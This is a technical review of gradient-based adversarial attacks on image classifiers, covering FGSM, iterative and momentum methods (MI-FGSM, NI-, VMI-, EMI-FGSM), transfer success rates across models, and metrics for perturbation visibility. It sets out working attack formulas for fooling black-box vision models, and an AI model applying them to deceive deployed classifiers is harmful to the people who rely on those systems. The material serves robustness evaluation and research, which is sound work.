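# Gradient momentum in iterative adversarial attacks and the visibility of the perturbation

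## Iterative attacks and the limit on pixel change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it, while a person still takes it for an ordinary input. In images, the alteration, called the perturbation, is usually a small change to a great many pixel values at once. In a famous case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled the original correctly, but it labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence.

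These attacks treat an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total, each between 0 and 255. The classifier turns these values into a probability for every class. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly that output fits the true label y of image x. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), which is close to zero when the classifier gives the true class a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls.

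An attacker raises the loss by changing the image while keeping the model's weights fixed. The attacker's main tool is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇J(x, y). For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients used to adjust the weights and lower the loss in training, computes all 150,528 rates in one pass.

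### The constrained problem

Without a limit the task is trivial. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every pixel value by more than half of its range can turn any picture into uniform grey. Researchers therefore look for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise J(x′, y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

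The perturbation budget ε limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm of the perturbation). It does not separately limit how many values change or the sum of the changes. With ε = 16, an attack can change a few pixels or change every pixel value by 16.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 and then kept to 16 or less, reasoning that people perceive such perturbations as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. That was a working judgement, and ε is only a rough guide to visibility. A budget of 16 is about 6 per cent of the pixel range from 0 to 255, and papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write it as 16/255.

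### One step, and why it uses the sign

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves the problem in a single move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1 (or by 0 where the entry is exactly zero), so practically every pixel value goes up or down by the full ε. This choice maximises a linear approximation of the loss. Close to x, a perturbation η changes the loss by roughly the sum of gᵢηᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i. Each term involves only one pixel value, and the limit ε applies to each value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time by setting ηᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The loss then rises by roughly ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|.

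Invisible changes to the inputs can have a large effect because their contributions to the output add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output changes by εmn. This grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any single input stays at ε. Random noise of the same strength does not add up this way because it is unrelated to the gradient, so its effects cancel on average.

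Suppose the gradient is 3 at one pixel value and −1 at another, with ε = 16. The sign step is (+16, −16), and the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 48 + 16 = 64. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled to just fit the limit, is (+16, −5.3), and the estimate is about 53. The sign step does better because the limit applies to each value separately, so the second value can also move by the full 16. But the sign step ignores the gradient's magnitude. The second value changes as much as the first even though its gradient is a third as large, and a value with a gradient of 0.001 would also have moved by 16.

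Researchers disagree about whether that loss of information is worth accepting. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) questions whether the sign is necessary, though it notes that signed gradients are still preferred under a per-pixel limit and that earlier experiments found them clearly better than raw gradients for FGSM. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes several replacements for the sign, including an attack that reformulates the problem without the constraint, uses the raw gradient and outperformed its signed counterpart. Mądry and colleagues, however, took sign steps because they make the step size simpler to choose. Each sign step changes a pixel value by a known amount, whatever the size of the gradient.

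### Many small steps

FGSM is only as good as the linear approximation it relies on, which is poor across a distance of 16. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The weakness also appears in success rates. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), FGSM produced an error rate of 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, for every budget from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in the permitted change made little difference.

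The remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, which its inventors called the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size. Clip works on each pixel value separately. If a value is more than ε from the original, Clip sets it to the nearest value within ε, and if it is below 0 or above 255, Clip sets it to 0 or 255. A pixel value that starts at 250 can therefore rise by at most 5, whatever ε is. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and, for ε = 16, twenty steps, which is four more than a value needs to change by 16.

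Later work on transfer mostly sets the step size to α = ε/T, where T is the number of iterations. The T steps add up to exactly ε, so no pixel value can change by more than the budget, and clipping is needed only to keep values between 0 and 255. A pixel value reaches the limit only if all its steps go in the same direction. With T = 1, the method is FGSM. The usual setting is ε = 16 and T = 10, which gives α = 1.6. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used it for their main comparison in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still adopts it as common practice for attacks that aim for any misclassification.

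Projected gradient descent, PGD, is a close relative that Mądry and colleagues made the standard tool for testing a model from the inside. It changes two things. The attack begins at a random point within the budget,

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε,

and the step size no longer depends on T:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

Π denotes projection, which moves a point to the nearest one within the budget. Under a per-pixel limit, projection is the same as clipping. In one set of experiments, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. These steps could move a pixel value 14 away from its start, so clipping is needed to enforce the limit, unlike under the rule α = ε/T. At ε = 16, the random start changes pixel values by about 8 on average before the attack uses any gradient, whereas I-FGSM starts from the clean image.

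Mądry and colleagues used the random start to compare many runs on the same image. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), runs from different starting points reached very similar losses, but their final perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. Many different perturbations therefore work about equally well on the model the attacker is using, so a method can choose among them by other criteria.

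### Who knows what, and which error counts

All these formulas need gradients, which an attacker can compute directly in a white-box attack, where the model's architecture and weights are available, but not in a black-box attack. Some black-box attackers send the model many queries and learn from its outputs. Others send no queries. They build the adversarial image on a model of their own and then present the finished image to the model under attack, which is called a transfer attack. The model that supplies the gradients is the source model (Wang and colleagues call it the surrogate), and the model under attack is the target model, or victim. According to Dong and colleagues, transfer works because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries around a given image.

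An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only with one particular wrong label y′ that the attacker has picked, and it lowers the loss for that label, so the plus sign in the update becomes a minus:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y′))).

The terminology is confusing because an untargeted attack still has a target model. Targeted transfer is harder, and Wang and colleagues allow it 300 iterations instead of 10.

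An attack can follow the formulas and stay within the budget without causing an error, and researchers still call its output an adversarial image. The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial images built on the source model that the target model also misclassifies.

Evaluators run these attacks to estimate how robust a model is before it goes into use and strangers can attack it. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because it is weak. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step adversarial images. At ε = 16, it classified 74 per cent of new one-step images correctly, close to its 78 per cent on clean ones, so an evaluator who tested only one-step attacks would have judged it nearly immune. Its accuracy was 1.5 per cent against an iterative attack that pushed each image towards its least likely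 class.

White-box tests are used to find the worst case, and transfer tests to estimate what an attacker without access to the network's gradients could do. The results can differ a good deal. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network to resist PGD. Its accuracy was 50 per cent when seven-step PGD used the network's own gradients, and 64 per cent when the gradients came from a separately trained copy.

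### Stronger at home, weaker abroad

With more iterations, a plain iterative attack fools the source model almost every time, but the resulting images usually fool other models less often than images made in one step. The table gives success rates in per cent at ε = 16, with the rate on the source model before the slash and the rate on the target model after it.

| Study | Source → target | FGSM | Iterative |
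|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, only images that fooled the source | Inception v3 → second copy of Inception v3 | 100 / 56 | 100 / 46 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, all images | the same pair | 65 / 52 | 78 / 51 |
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 → Inception v4 | 72.3 / 28.2 | 100.0 / 22.8 |
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v4 → Inception v3 | 61.0 / 32.7 | 99.9 / 35.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 49.2 / 54.6 | 99.6 / 36.5 |

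The size of the effect depends on which images are counted. When Kurakin and colleagues, who first reported it, counted only images that had already fooled the source model, FGSM led by 10 to 21 percentage points across the twelve pairs of different models. When they counted every image, the lead shrank to between 1 and 10 points. A likely reason is that FGSM fools the source model on fewer images, presumably the easier ones, and these tend to fool the target model as well.

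The effect also appears without the filter. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly, whether or not the attack succeeded on the source model. One step still transferred better in 22 of 24 pairs, and both exceptions had Inception v3 as the target. When they raised the number of iterations from 1 to 10 within the same budget, the success of I-FGSM on unseen models gradually fell.

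The common explanation for the poorer transfer of iterative attacks is overfitting. The perturbation fits the source model more closely with each new gradient, including peculiarities that no other model shares. Kurakin and colleagues offered this as one possibility but did not test it. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) derives that many short steps produce larger interactions than one long step of the same total length. Larger interactions mean that the effect of changing one part of the image depends more on what happens to the other parts. Earlier work had linked them to poorer transfer.

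Dong and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to its greedy updates. It takes each step from the gradient at the current point alone, so it can easily end in a poor local maximum of the loss that may exist only for the source model. FGSM avoids this problem only because it is too crude to fit even the source model well. Their solution, MI-FGSM, keeps the small steps but uses the sign of an accumulated gradient instead of the current one.

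## How accumulated gradients steady the attack direction

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, keeps a running sum of past gradients, g. The attack sets α = ε/T, starts with x₀ = x and g₀ = 0, and repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Each iteration begins with the gradient at the current image xₜ. The attack divides this gradient by its L1 norm ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It multiplies the sum from the previous iteration by the decay factor μ and adds the normalised gradient. Then it moves every pixel value by α, up where the new sum is positive and down where it is negative. Each iteration requires one gradient computation, as in I-FGSM. When μ = 0, the previous sum drops out and the method is I-FGSM.

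### Normalisation and the sign

Dong and colleagues normalise the gradient because they noticed that its scale varies between iterations, and they add that any norm would work. Such variation is expected with the cross-entropy loss because its gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. On a clean image with p = 0.99, this factor is 0.01. Once the attack has pushed p down to 0.01, the factor is 0.99, so the gradient is about a hundred times larger, other things being equal. A raw sum would then consist almost entirely of gradients from the later iterations, whatever the value of μ. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm makes the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, so μ alone sets the weight of each iteration. I-FGSM does not need this step because the sign of a single gradient does not depend on its scale.

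Momentum itself comes from general optimisation, where Polyak introduced it in 1964. In the ordinary version, often called the heavy-ball method, the accumulated gradient v sets the length of each step as well as its direction:

vₜ₊₁ = μ · vₜ + ∇J(xₜ),  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · vₜ₊₁.

If the gradient stays the same for many iterations, v grows towards 1/(1 − μ) times that gradient, which is ten times at μ = 0.9. Heavy-ball momentum therefore speeds up wherever successive gradients agree. MI-FGSM cannot speed up in this way because a pixel value moves by α whether its entry in the sum is large or barely above zero. The sum sets only the direction of the move. This is also why μ = 1 works in MI-FGSM. With that setting in the heavy-ball method, v would never fade and the search would keep running past the optimum, whereas MI-FGSM uses the sign to cap every step at α and usually stops after ten steps.

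Suppose the normalised gradients for one pixel value over five iterations are 3, −1, −1, 2 and −1, in some small unit, and would be the same whichever steps the attack took. I-FGSM uses the sign of each gradient, so it steps up, down, down, up, down. With μ = 1, the running sums are 3, 2, 1, 3 and 2, and all five steps go up. With μ = 0.5, the sums are 3, 0.5, −0.75, 1.6 and −0.2, so the steps go up, up, down, up, down. The larger μ is, the more the later gradients must oppose the earlier ones to reverse the step direction.

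### How much the past weighs

Written out in full, the accumulated gradient after t iterations is

gₜ = ĝₜ + μ · ĝₜ₋₁ + μ² · ĝₜ₋₂ + … + μᵗ⁻¹ · ĝ₁,

where ĝₖ is the normalised gradient from iteration k. The current gradient always has weight 1. All the weights together come to (1 − μᵗ)/(1 − μ), or simply to t when μ = 1. The current gradient's share of the total is therefore (1 − μ)/(1 − μᵗ), or 1/t when μ = 1. At the tenth iteration the shares are as follows.

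| μ | Current gradient | Latest three gradients | First gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% |

At μ = 1 the attack gives all its gradients equal weight. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked near this setting. At μ = 2 earlier gradients get more weight than later ones. By the tenth step, the first gradient has a weight of 512 and the other nine have a combined weight of 511, so at a pixel value where all ten gradients were equally large, the first would determine the sign of every step. If this happened at every pixel value, the ten steps of ε/10 would produce the same perturbation as FGSM's single step of ε.

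When μ is below 1, the current gradient's share levels off at 1 − μ, however long the attack runs. When μ = 1, it keeps falling and would reach a third of one per cent after 300 iterations. Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues (2021), in *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?*, consider this a drawback of MI-FGSM because the update comes to depend too heavily on old gradients, computed at images the attack has since moved away from. These shares describe the image as a whole, since every normalised gradient has the same total size, but at a single pixel value a large current gradient can still outweigh nine small earlier ones.

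### The original evidence

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four ordinarily trained ImageNet classifiers and three adversarially trained ones, whose training data included adversarial images, some built on other models. On the same 1,000 images and at the usual settings, with μ = 1, momentum raised the transfer success rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 from 22.8 to 48.8 per cent. The attack still fooled Inception v3 every time. Across the twelve pairs of different ordinarily trained models, momentum raised the transfer rate by 19 to 41 percentage points and more than doubled it in ten. With momentum, the iterative attack also transferred better than FGSM in every pair, so an attacker no longer had to choose between an attack that was strong on the source model and one that transferred well.

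The adversarially trained targets were much harder to fool. Images from Inception v3 fooled them 8 to 15 per cent of the time, up from 4 to 8 per cent without momentum, and no single source model gave a rate above 26.1 per cent. Images built on six models at once, with 20 iterations, fooled a seventh, adversarially trained model 23 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 19 per cent for I-FGSM under the same conditions.

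As the number of iterations grows to ten, the success of MI-FGSM on unseen models stays high, while that of I-FGSM falls. Dong and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over the 1,000 images. This is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, which they took as a sign that its update direction is more stable.

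That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the accumulated gradients of two neighbouring iterations share most of their terms. Even if μ = 1 and the ten gradients were of equal length and unrelated to one another, the cosine similarity between the sums at iterations t and t + 1 would be √(t/(t + 1)). This is 0.71 for the first two sums and 0.95 for the last two. Taking signs lowers these figures to about 0.5 and 0.8 if the entries follow a normal distribution. A high similarity thus shows that the attack has smoothed its path, but the evidence that the smoothed path is better comes from the transfer rates.

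Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, measured the cosine similarity between gradients from different iterations, before and after accumulation. Before accumulation, it was close to zero. After accumulation, it rose over the first few iterations and then levelled off. The accumulated gradients of iterations 1 and 3 were nearly 0.3 less similar than those of iterations 8 and 10. Wang and colleagues argue that this similarity matters for the attack because, to a first approximation, a step based on the gradient of one iteration raises the loss at the image of another only to the extent that the two gradients agree. On this view, the early steps of MI-FGSM are its weak point, since the sum then contains only one or two gradients.

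Their remedy is to accumulate gradients before the main attack begins. The attack first runs five trial iterations with steps ten times the normal length, then restarts from the clean image, keeping only the accumulated gradient. For examples transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, this raised the success rate from 44.4 to 54.1 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the long trial steps, which sample gradients across a wider area, rather than from the larger accumulated gradient itself.

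Dong and colleagues also varied the budget ε from 1 to 40, with a step size of 1. Success on an unseen ResNet-152 grew roughly linearly with ε for every method, and fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker using MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller ε, though not necessarily with a smaller average change. In 2017 the method won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). The organisers tested the adversarial images, with budgets between 4 and 16, against every defence that competitors had submitted. The untargeted entry combined eight source models and used the usual settings of ten iterations and μ = 1.

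### Why the steadier direction transfers better

Dong and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that I-FGSM gets trapped in poor local maxima, small regions around the image where only the source model makes errors. Past gradients carry MI-FGSM across these regions, much as momentum carries an optimiser through narrow valleys and over small humps in training.

This idea rests on an analogy that Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) spell out in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. The pixel values of the adversarial image correspond to the weights of a network in training, the source model to the training data, and the target model to the test data. Transfer then corresponds to generalisation, and a better optimiser may improve either.

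I-FGSM's success rate on other models falls the longer it runs, which fits the idea that it gets stuck in a local maximum, but also fits any other account of overfitting. Nobody in these experiments located a maximum or showed that one attack was stuck in it while the other had left. The gradient measurements by Wang, Chen and colleagues do not obviously favour this explanation either. Near a maximum, a fixed step tends to overshoot and the next gradient then points back, so the cosine similarity between successive gradients would probably be negative. They found values close to zero, which suggests that the path wanders more than it bounces back and forth. Ten steps may also be too few for an attack to settle anywhere.

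Zhang and colleagues focus on the sign of the gradient. Using only the sign gives every pixel value the same step size, which in effect amplifies gradients near zero. Most entries of an input gradient lie near zero, and their signs are the least reliable because a slight change in the image can reverse them. Adding up gradients from several iterations cancels the accidental part, so the sign of the sum is more reliable than the sign of any single gradient.

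An idealised example shows roughly how large this effect is. If a pixel value has a constant underlying gradient of 0.2, and each iteration adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single gradient has the right sign 58 per cent of the time and the sum of ten has it 74 per cent of the time. With an underlying gradient of 2, a single gradient is already right 98 per cent of the time, so summing helps mainly where the gradient is weak. The example ignores the fact that real gradients also change as the attack alters the image.

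If the problem is unreliable signs, an attack that doesn't use the sign should not need momentum. Zhang and colleagues built such an attack. They divide the current gradient by its mean absolute value, multiply by α and add the result to the image, clipping at ε. Each pixel value changes in proportion to its gradient, and the average change per step, before clipping, is the same as for a sign step. They also tried capping the largest gradients first, but the version without a cap did best in most cases. The table gives their transfer success rates in per cent for I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and the momentum-free method, in that order, from targeted attacks in which three source models supplied the gradients and a fourth model was the target. With DI, the attack randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. With TI, it smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, and with Po, it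 uses a loss designed for targeted attacks.

| Combined with | Average of four targets | ResNet-152 as target |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.8 / 3.5 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 / 1.4 |
| DI | 9.8 / 21.0 / 24.4 | 2.7 / 13.1 / 9.3 |
| TI | 1.1 / 4.6 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 1.4 / 2.8 |
| TI and DI | 11.8 / 22.6 / 28.5 | 3.3 / 14.1 / 11.7 |
| TI, DI and Po | 15.2 / 29.2 / 35.2 | 5.2 / 17.6 / 15.4 |

On average, the momentum-free method wins every time, with a smaller average change to the image. This is good evidence that taking the sign discards useful information. But the claim that momentum is therefore unnecessary goes too far, because MI-FGSM still did better in four of the five set-ups against ResNet-152, the hardest of the four targets.

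An older result is more damaging to the idea that repairing signs is all that momentum does. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues replace the limit on each pixel value by a limit on the L2 norm of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂,

which contains no sign, so each pixel value moves in proportion to its accumulated gradient. They built the images on six of their seven models and tried them on the seventh. Momentum raised the transfer success rate from 65.3 to 89.7 per cent when Inception v3 was the unseen model, and by 24 to 37 points across all seven. In their comparable experiment with the sign step, using three source models and an unseen fourth, the gain was 16 to 26 points. The two set-ups differ too much for the sizes to be compared closely, but the benefit plainly does not vanish with the sign. Averaging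 may still be the cause, since noise in the gradient can mislead a proportional step as well as a sign step. The special role of near-zero values cannot be the whole of it.

Dong and colleagues suggest a simpler possible explanation: steadier directions make the L2 norm of the perturbation larger, which may help transfer. Steps that change direction partly cancel, so two attacks with the same ε can end at very different distances from the original image. The experiment without the sign does not rule this out. Its steps all have the same length, but ten steps at right angles to one another end only about a third as far from the start as ten in a straight line, so I-FGM, the version without momentum, probably left much of its L2 budget unused. Zhang and colleagues also allow that a larger average change might improve transfer, though they regard it as a side effect. A fair test has to compare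 attacks at equal norm, which neither group did here. Still, the momentum-free attack transferred better on average with less change, so a larger perturbation is not the only way to improve transfer.

There is also a mathematical argument, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020). It concerns the interactions between parts of the perturbation, which go with poorer transfer when they are large. The paper contains a proof that momentum makes them smaller on average. The proof treats a simplified attack that moves by α times the plain average of all gradients so far. If g is the gradient at the clean image and H the matrix of second derivatives, then after m steps the perturbation is approximately

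α · m · g + α² · (m(m − 1)/4) · H g.

Without averaging, the same expansion gives m(m − 1)/2 in place of m(m − 1)/4. Averaging halves the second term, through which pixels influence one another, because each step gives less weight to the later gradients, which contain more of H. This result leaves out higher-order terms, and the simplified attack has no sign step, so how far it applies to MI-FGSM is an open question.

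The explanations are partly compatible. Averaging removes accidents of the current gradient, straightens the path and enlarges the perturbation, and the final image may well lie in a different region of the loss. For visibility, the main question is whether the larger perturbation helps the attack succeed or is only a side effect of averaging.

### Variants and what they accumulate

Several successors keep the running sum and the sign step of MI-FGSM and change only the gradient that goes into the sum.

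NI-FGSM, from Lin and colleagues, looks ahead. It takes the gradient at a point further along the accumulated direction,

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ,

and adds that gradient to the sum in place of the one at xₜ. The idea is Nesterov's, from 1983. If the accumulated direction is about to carry the image past a good point, the gradient taken ahead of time already contains the correction. In Nesterov's original method, the momentum part of the next step leads exactly to the look-ahead point, and the new gradient only adjusts the landing. The sign breaks this link. NI-FGSM looks ahead by an amount proportional to g and then moves every pixel value by α regardless, so it never visits the point at which it took the gradient.

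The scale of g, which has no effect on MI-FGSM, determines how far NI-FGSM looks ahead. If each gradient is divided by the sum of its absolute entries, as L1 normalisation specifies, those entries add up to 1 over about 268,000 pixel values for a 299 by 299 image. The look-ahead would then move a typical pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level, and NI-FGSM would be practically the same as MI-FGSM. The look-ahead reaches a useful size only if the program divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum. Lin and colleagues did find that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at the same number of iterations, and that it needed fewer iterations to reach the same success rate, in tests with Inception v3 as the source and between 4 and 16 iterations.

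VMI-FGSM draws on the surroundings of the path. Wang and He, in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, observe that MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM use gradients only from points along the way. At each iteration they also compute the gradient at 20 random points around the current image, average these and subtract the gradient at the image itself:

V(xₜ) = average of ∇J over the neighbours of xₜ − ∇J(xₜ, y).

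V is called the gradient variance, although it is a list of differences and not a variance in the statistical sense. The next iteration adds V to the new gradient before normalising, so the attack accumulates ∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁). If it added V(xₜ) instead, the two copies of ∇J(xₜ, y) would cancel and leave the neighbourhood average. VMI-FGSM therefore comes close to replacing each gradient with an average over its surroundings. When ε is 16, the neighbours can differ from the current image by up to 24 at each pixel value. This does not break the budget, because the neighbours are used only to compute gradients. The transfer success rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 was 43.6 per cent with MI-FGSM and 71.7 per cent with VMI-FGSM, which needs 21 gradients per iteration instead of one.

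In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked whether the accumulated gradient is the best direction for looking ahead. They first tried using only the previous iteration's gradient. Adversarial examples made this way on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 60.2 per cent of the time, against 51.9 for NI-FGSM and 44.5 for MI-FGSM, so the older gradients seem to make the look-ahead worse even though they improve the step. The full method, EMI-FGSM, samples 11 points along that direction, on both sides of the current image, and adds the average of their gradients to the accumulated gradient. This raised the success rate to 72.7 per cent and needs about half as many gradients per iteration as VMI-FGSM.

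Both sampling methods average gradients over nearby images as well as over iterations, and each improves on MI-FGSM by about as much as MI-FGSM improved on I-FGSM. This would be expected if noise in individual gradients is a large part of the problem. However, the methods being compared do not use equal amounts of computation. The trial iterations of Wang, Chen and colleagues add only five gradient computations to the whole attack. Combined with transformations of the input image, they gave results comparable to variance tuning in less than a tenth of the time.

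### Where MI-FGSM stands in 2026

Success rates from different papers rarely match, because the models, images and code differ. In a benchmark published in 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 27 gradient-based attacks in the same way, at the usual settings and with ResNet-50 as the source model. The targets are VGG-16, six other ordinarily trained networks, including several vision transformers, and five defences. The published average also includes ResNet-50, which nearly every iterative attack fools almost always. The last column gives the average without ResNet-50, calculated from the published rates. All figures are percentages.

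| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT (a vision transformer) | Published average | Average without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| FGSM | 54.6 | 11.9 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 15.4 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| MI-FGSM with trial iterations | 72.6 | 18.9 | 44.7 | 40.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 31.9 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | 84.7 | 25.2 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
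| PGN | 88.7 | 50.1 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

MI-FGSM now ranks low among the 27 attacks. Twenty have a higher published average, one has the same, and five have a lower one, including FGSM and I-FGSM. On unseen models, MI-FGSM still scores 11 points higher than I-FGSM, but it leads FGSM by only about 4 points, and by 3 on VGG-16, far less than in the 2017 experiments. The look-ahead in NI-FGSM adds only 2 points.

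Momentum makes almost no difference against some defences. The adversarially trained model misclassifies 39.7 per cent of the images from I-FGSM, 40.0 per cent of those from FGSM and 40.6 per cent of those from MI-FGSM. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a successful attack, so the model would probably get most of these images wrong without any attack.

MI-FGSM is now used mainly as a component of other attacks. Wang and colleagues use it as the default basis for attacks that transform the input image, change the loss or combine several source models, and they name momentum first among the lessons they draw from the gradient-based attacks. The two best performers in the table, MEF and PGN, look for flat maxima, where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. Their lead supports the view that the kind of maximum an attack reaches affects transfer. But both search for flat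 maxima using gradients from points near the current image, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from flatness and how much from a less noisy direction.

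## What makes a perturbation visible

With ε = 16, an attack can change a single pixel value in a photograph by 16, which hardly anyone would notice, or change every value by 16, which can cover the whole picture with grain. Zhang and colleagues use these two extremes to argue that attacks with equal ε need not be equally visible, and they add a second measure to record the difference.

### How much changes

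Their measure is the average pixel discrepancy, APD, the mean absolute change over all N pixel values:

APD = (1/N) · Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

Under a budget of ε, APD lies between 0 and ε. The L2 norm, √(Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), gives large changes more weight than APD does and grows with the size of the image. Dividing it by √N gives the root-mean-square change, which is on the same scale as APD and never smaller than it. A lower value of either measure means less change. The table compares four perturbations of a 224 by 224 colour image.

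| Perturbation | Largest change | APD | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value changes by 16 | 16 | 0.0001 | 16 |
| Every value changes by 8 | 8 | 8 | 3,104 |
| Half of the values change by 16 | 16 | 8 | 4,389 |
| Every value changes by 16 | 16 | 16 | 6,208 |

Neither APD nor the L2 norm depends on how the changes are arranged in the image. Raising every pixel value by 8 makes a photograph slightly brighter. Raising a random half of the values by 8 and lowering the rest by 8 makes it grainy, but both measures are the same for the two altered images. In an experiment in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people saw an original image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by the L1 norm, which is APD multiplied by N.

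Position matters because texture hides changes and smooth areas expose them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, borrow a model from image compression that estimates, for each pixel, the largest change people would fail to notice. One part of the model depends on the brightness of the surroundings. It allows a change of 17 levels in a black area, 3 just above mid-grey and 6 in white. The other part, T, is large where filters detect strong edges and texture. If L is the brightness part, the total allowance is

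T + L − 0.3 · min(T, L),

where the subtraction corrects for overlap between the two effects. By this estimate, a change of 16 in a smooth, mid-grey sky is about five times the noticeable amount, while dense foliage might conceal it. A sign step moves the sky and the foliage by the same amount.

### SSIM, LPIPS and FID

The structural similarity index, SSIM, takes some account of texture. It compares small matching windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and structure, then averages the results. For one window,

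SSIM = (2mm′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((m² + m′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂)).

Here m and m′ are the mean pixel values of the original and altered windows, v and v′ their variances, and s the covariance between them. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by zero. Scores range from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1.

A random perturbation of +16 or −16 that leaves the mean unchanged lowers SSIM much more in a flat window than in a textured one, although APD is 16 in both. In a perfectly flat window, v and s are 0 and v′ is 256, so SSIM drops to 0.19. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 50, SSIM is 0.95.

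SSIM is less reliable for colour and for small shifts. *Anti-I2V* (2026), on protecting photographs from misuse in video generation, argues that SSIM penalises colour changes that people barely notice. This argument favours the paper's own method, which had the lowest SSIM of the six compared, at 0.80, but a mid-range LPIPS. Some researchers therefore measure colour separately. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) uses CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour difference in which lower is better. As for shifts, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it lowered SSIM more than an adversarial perturbation with ε = 8 did.

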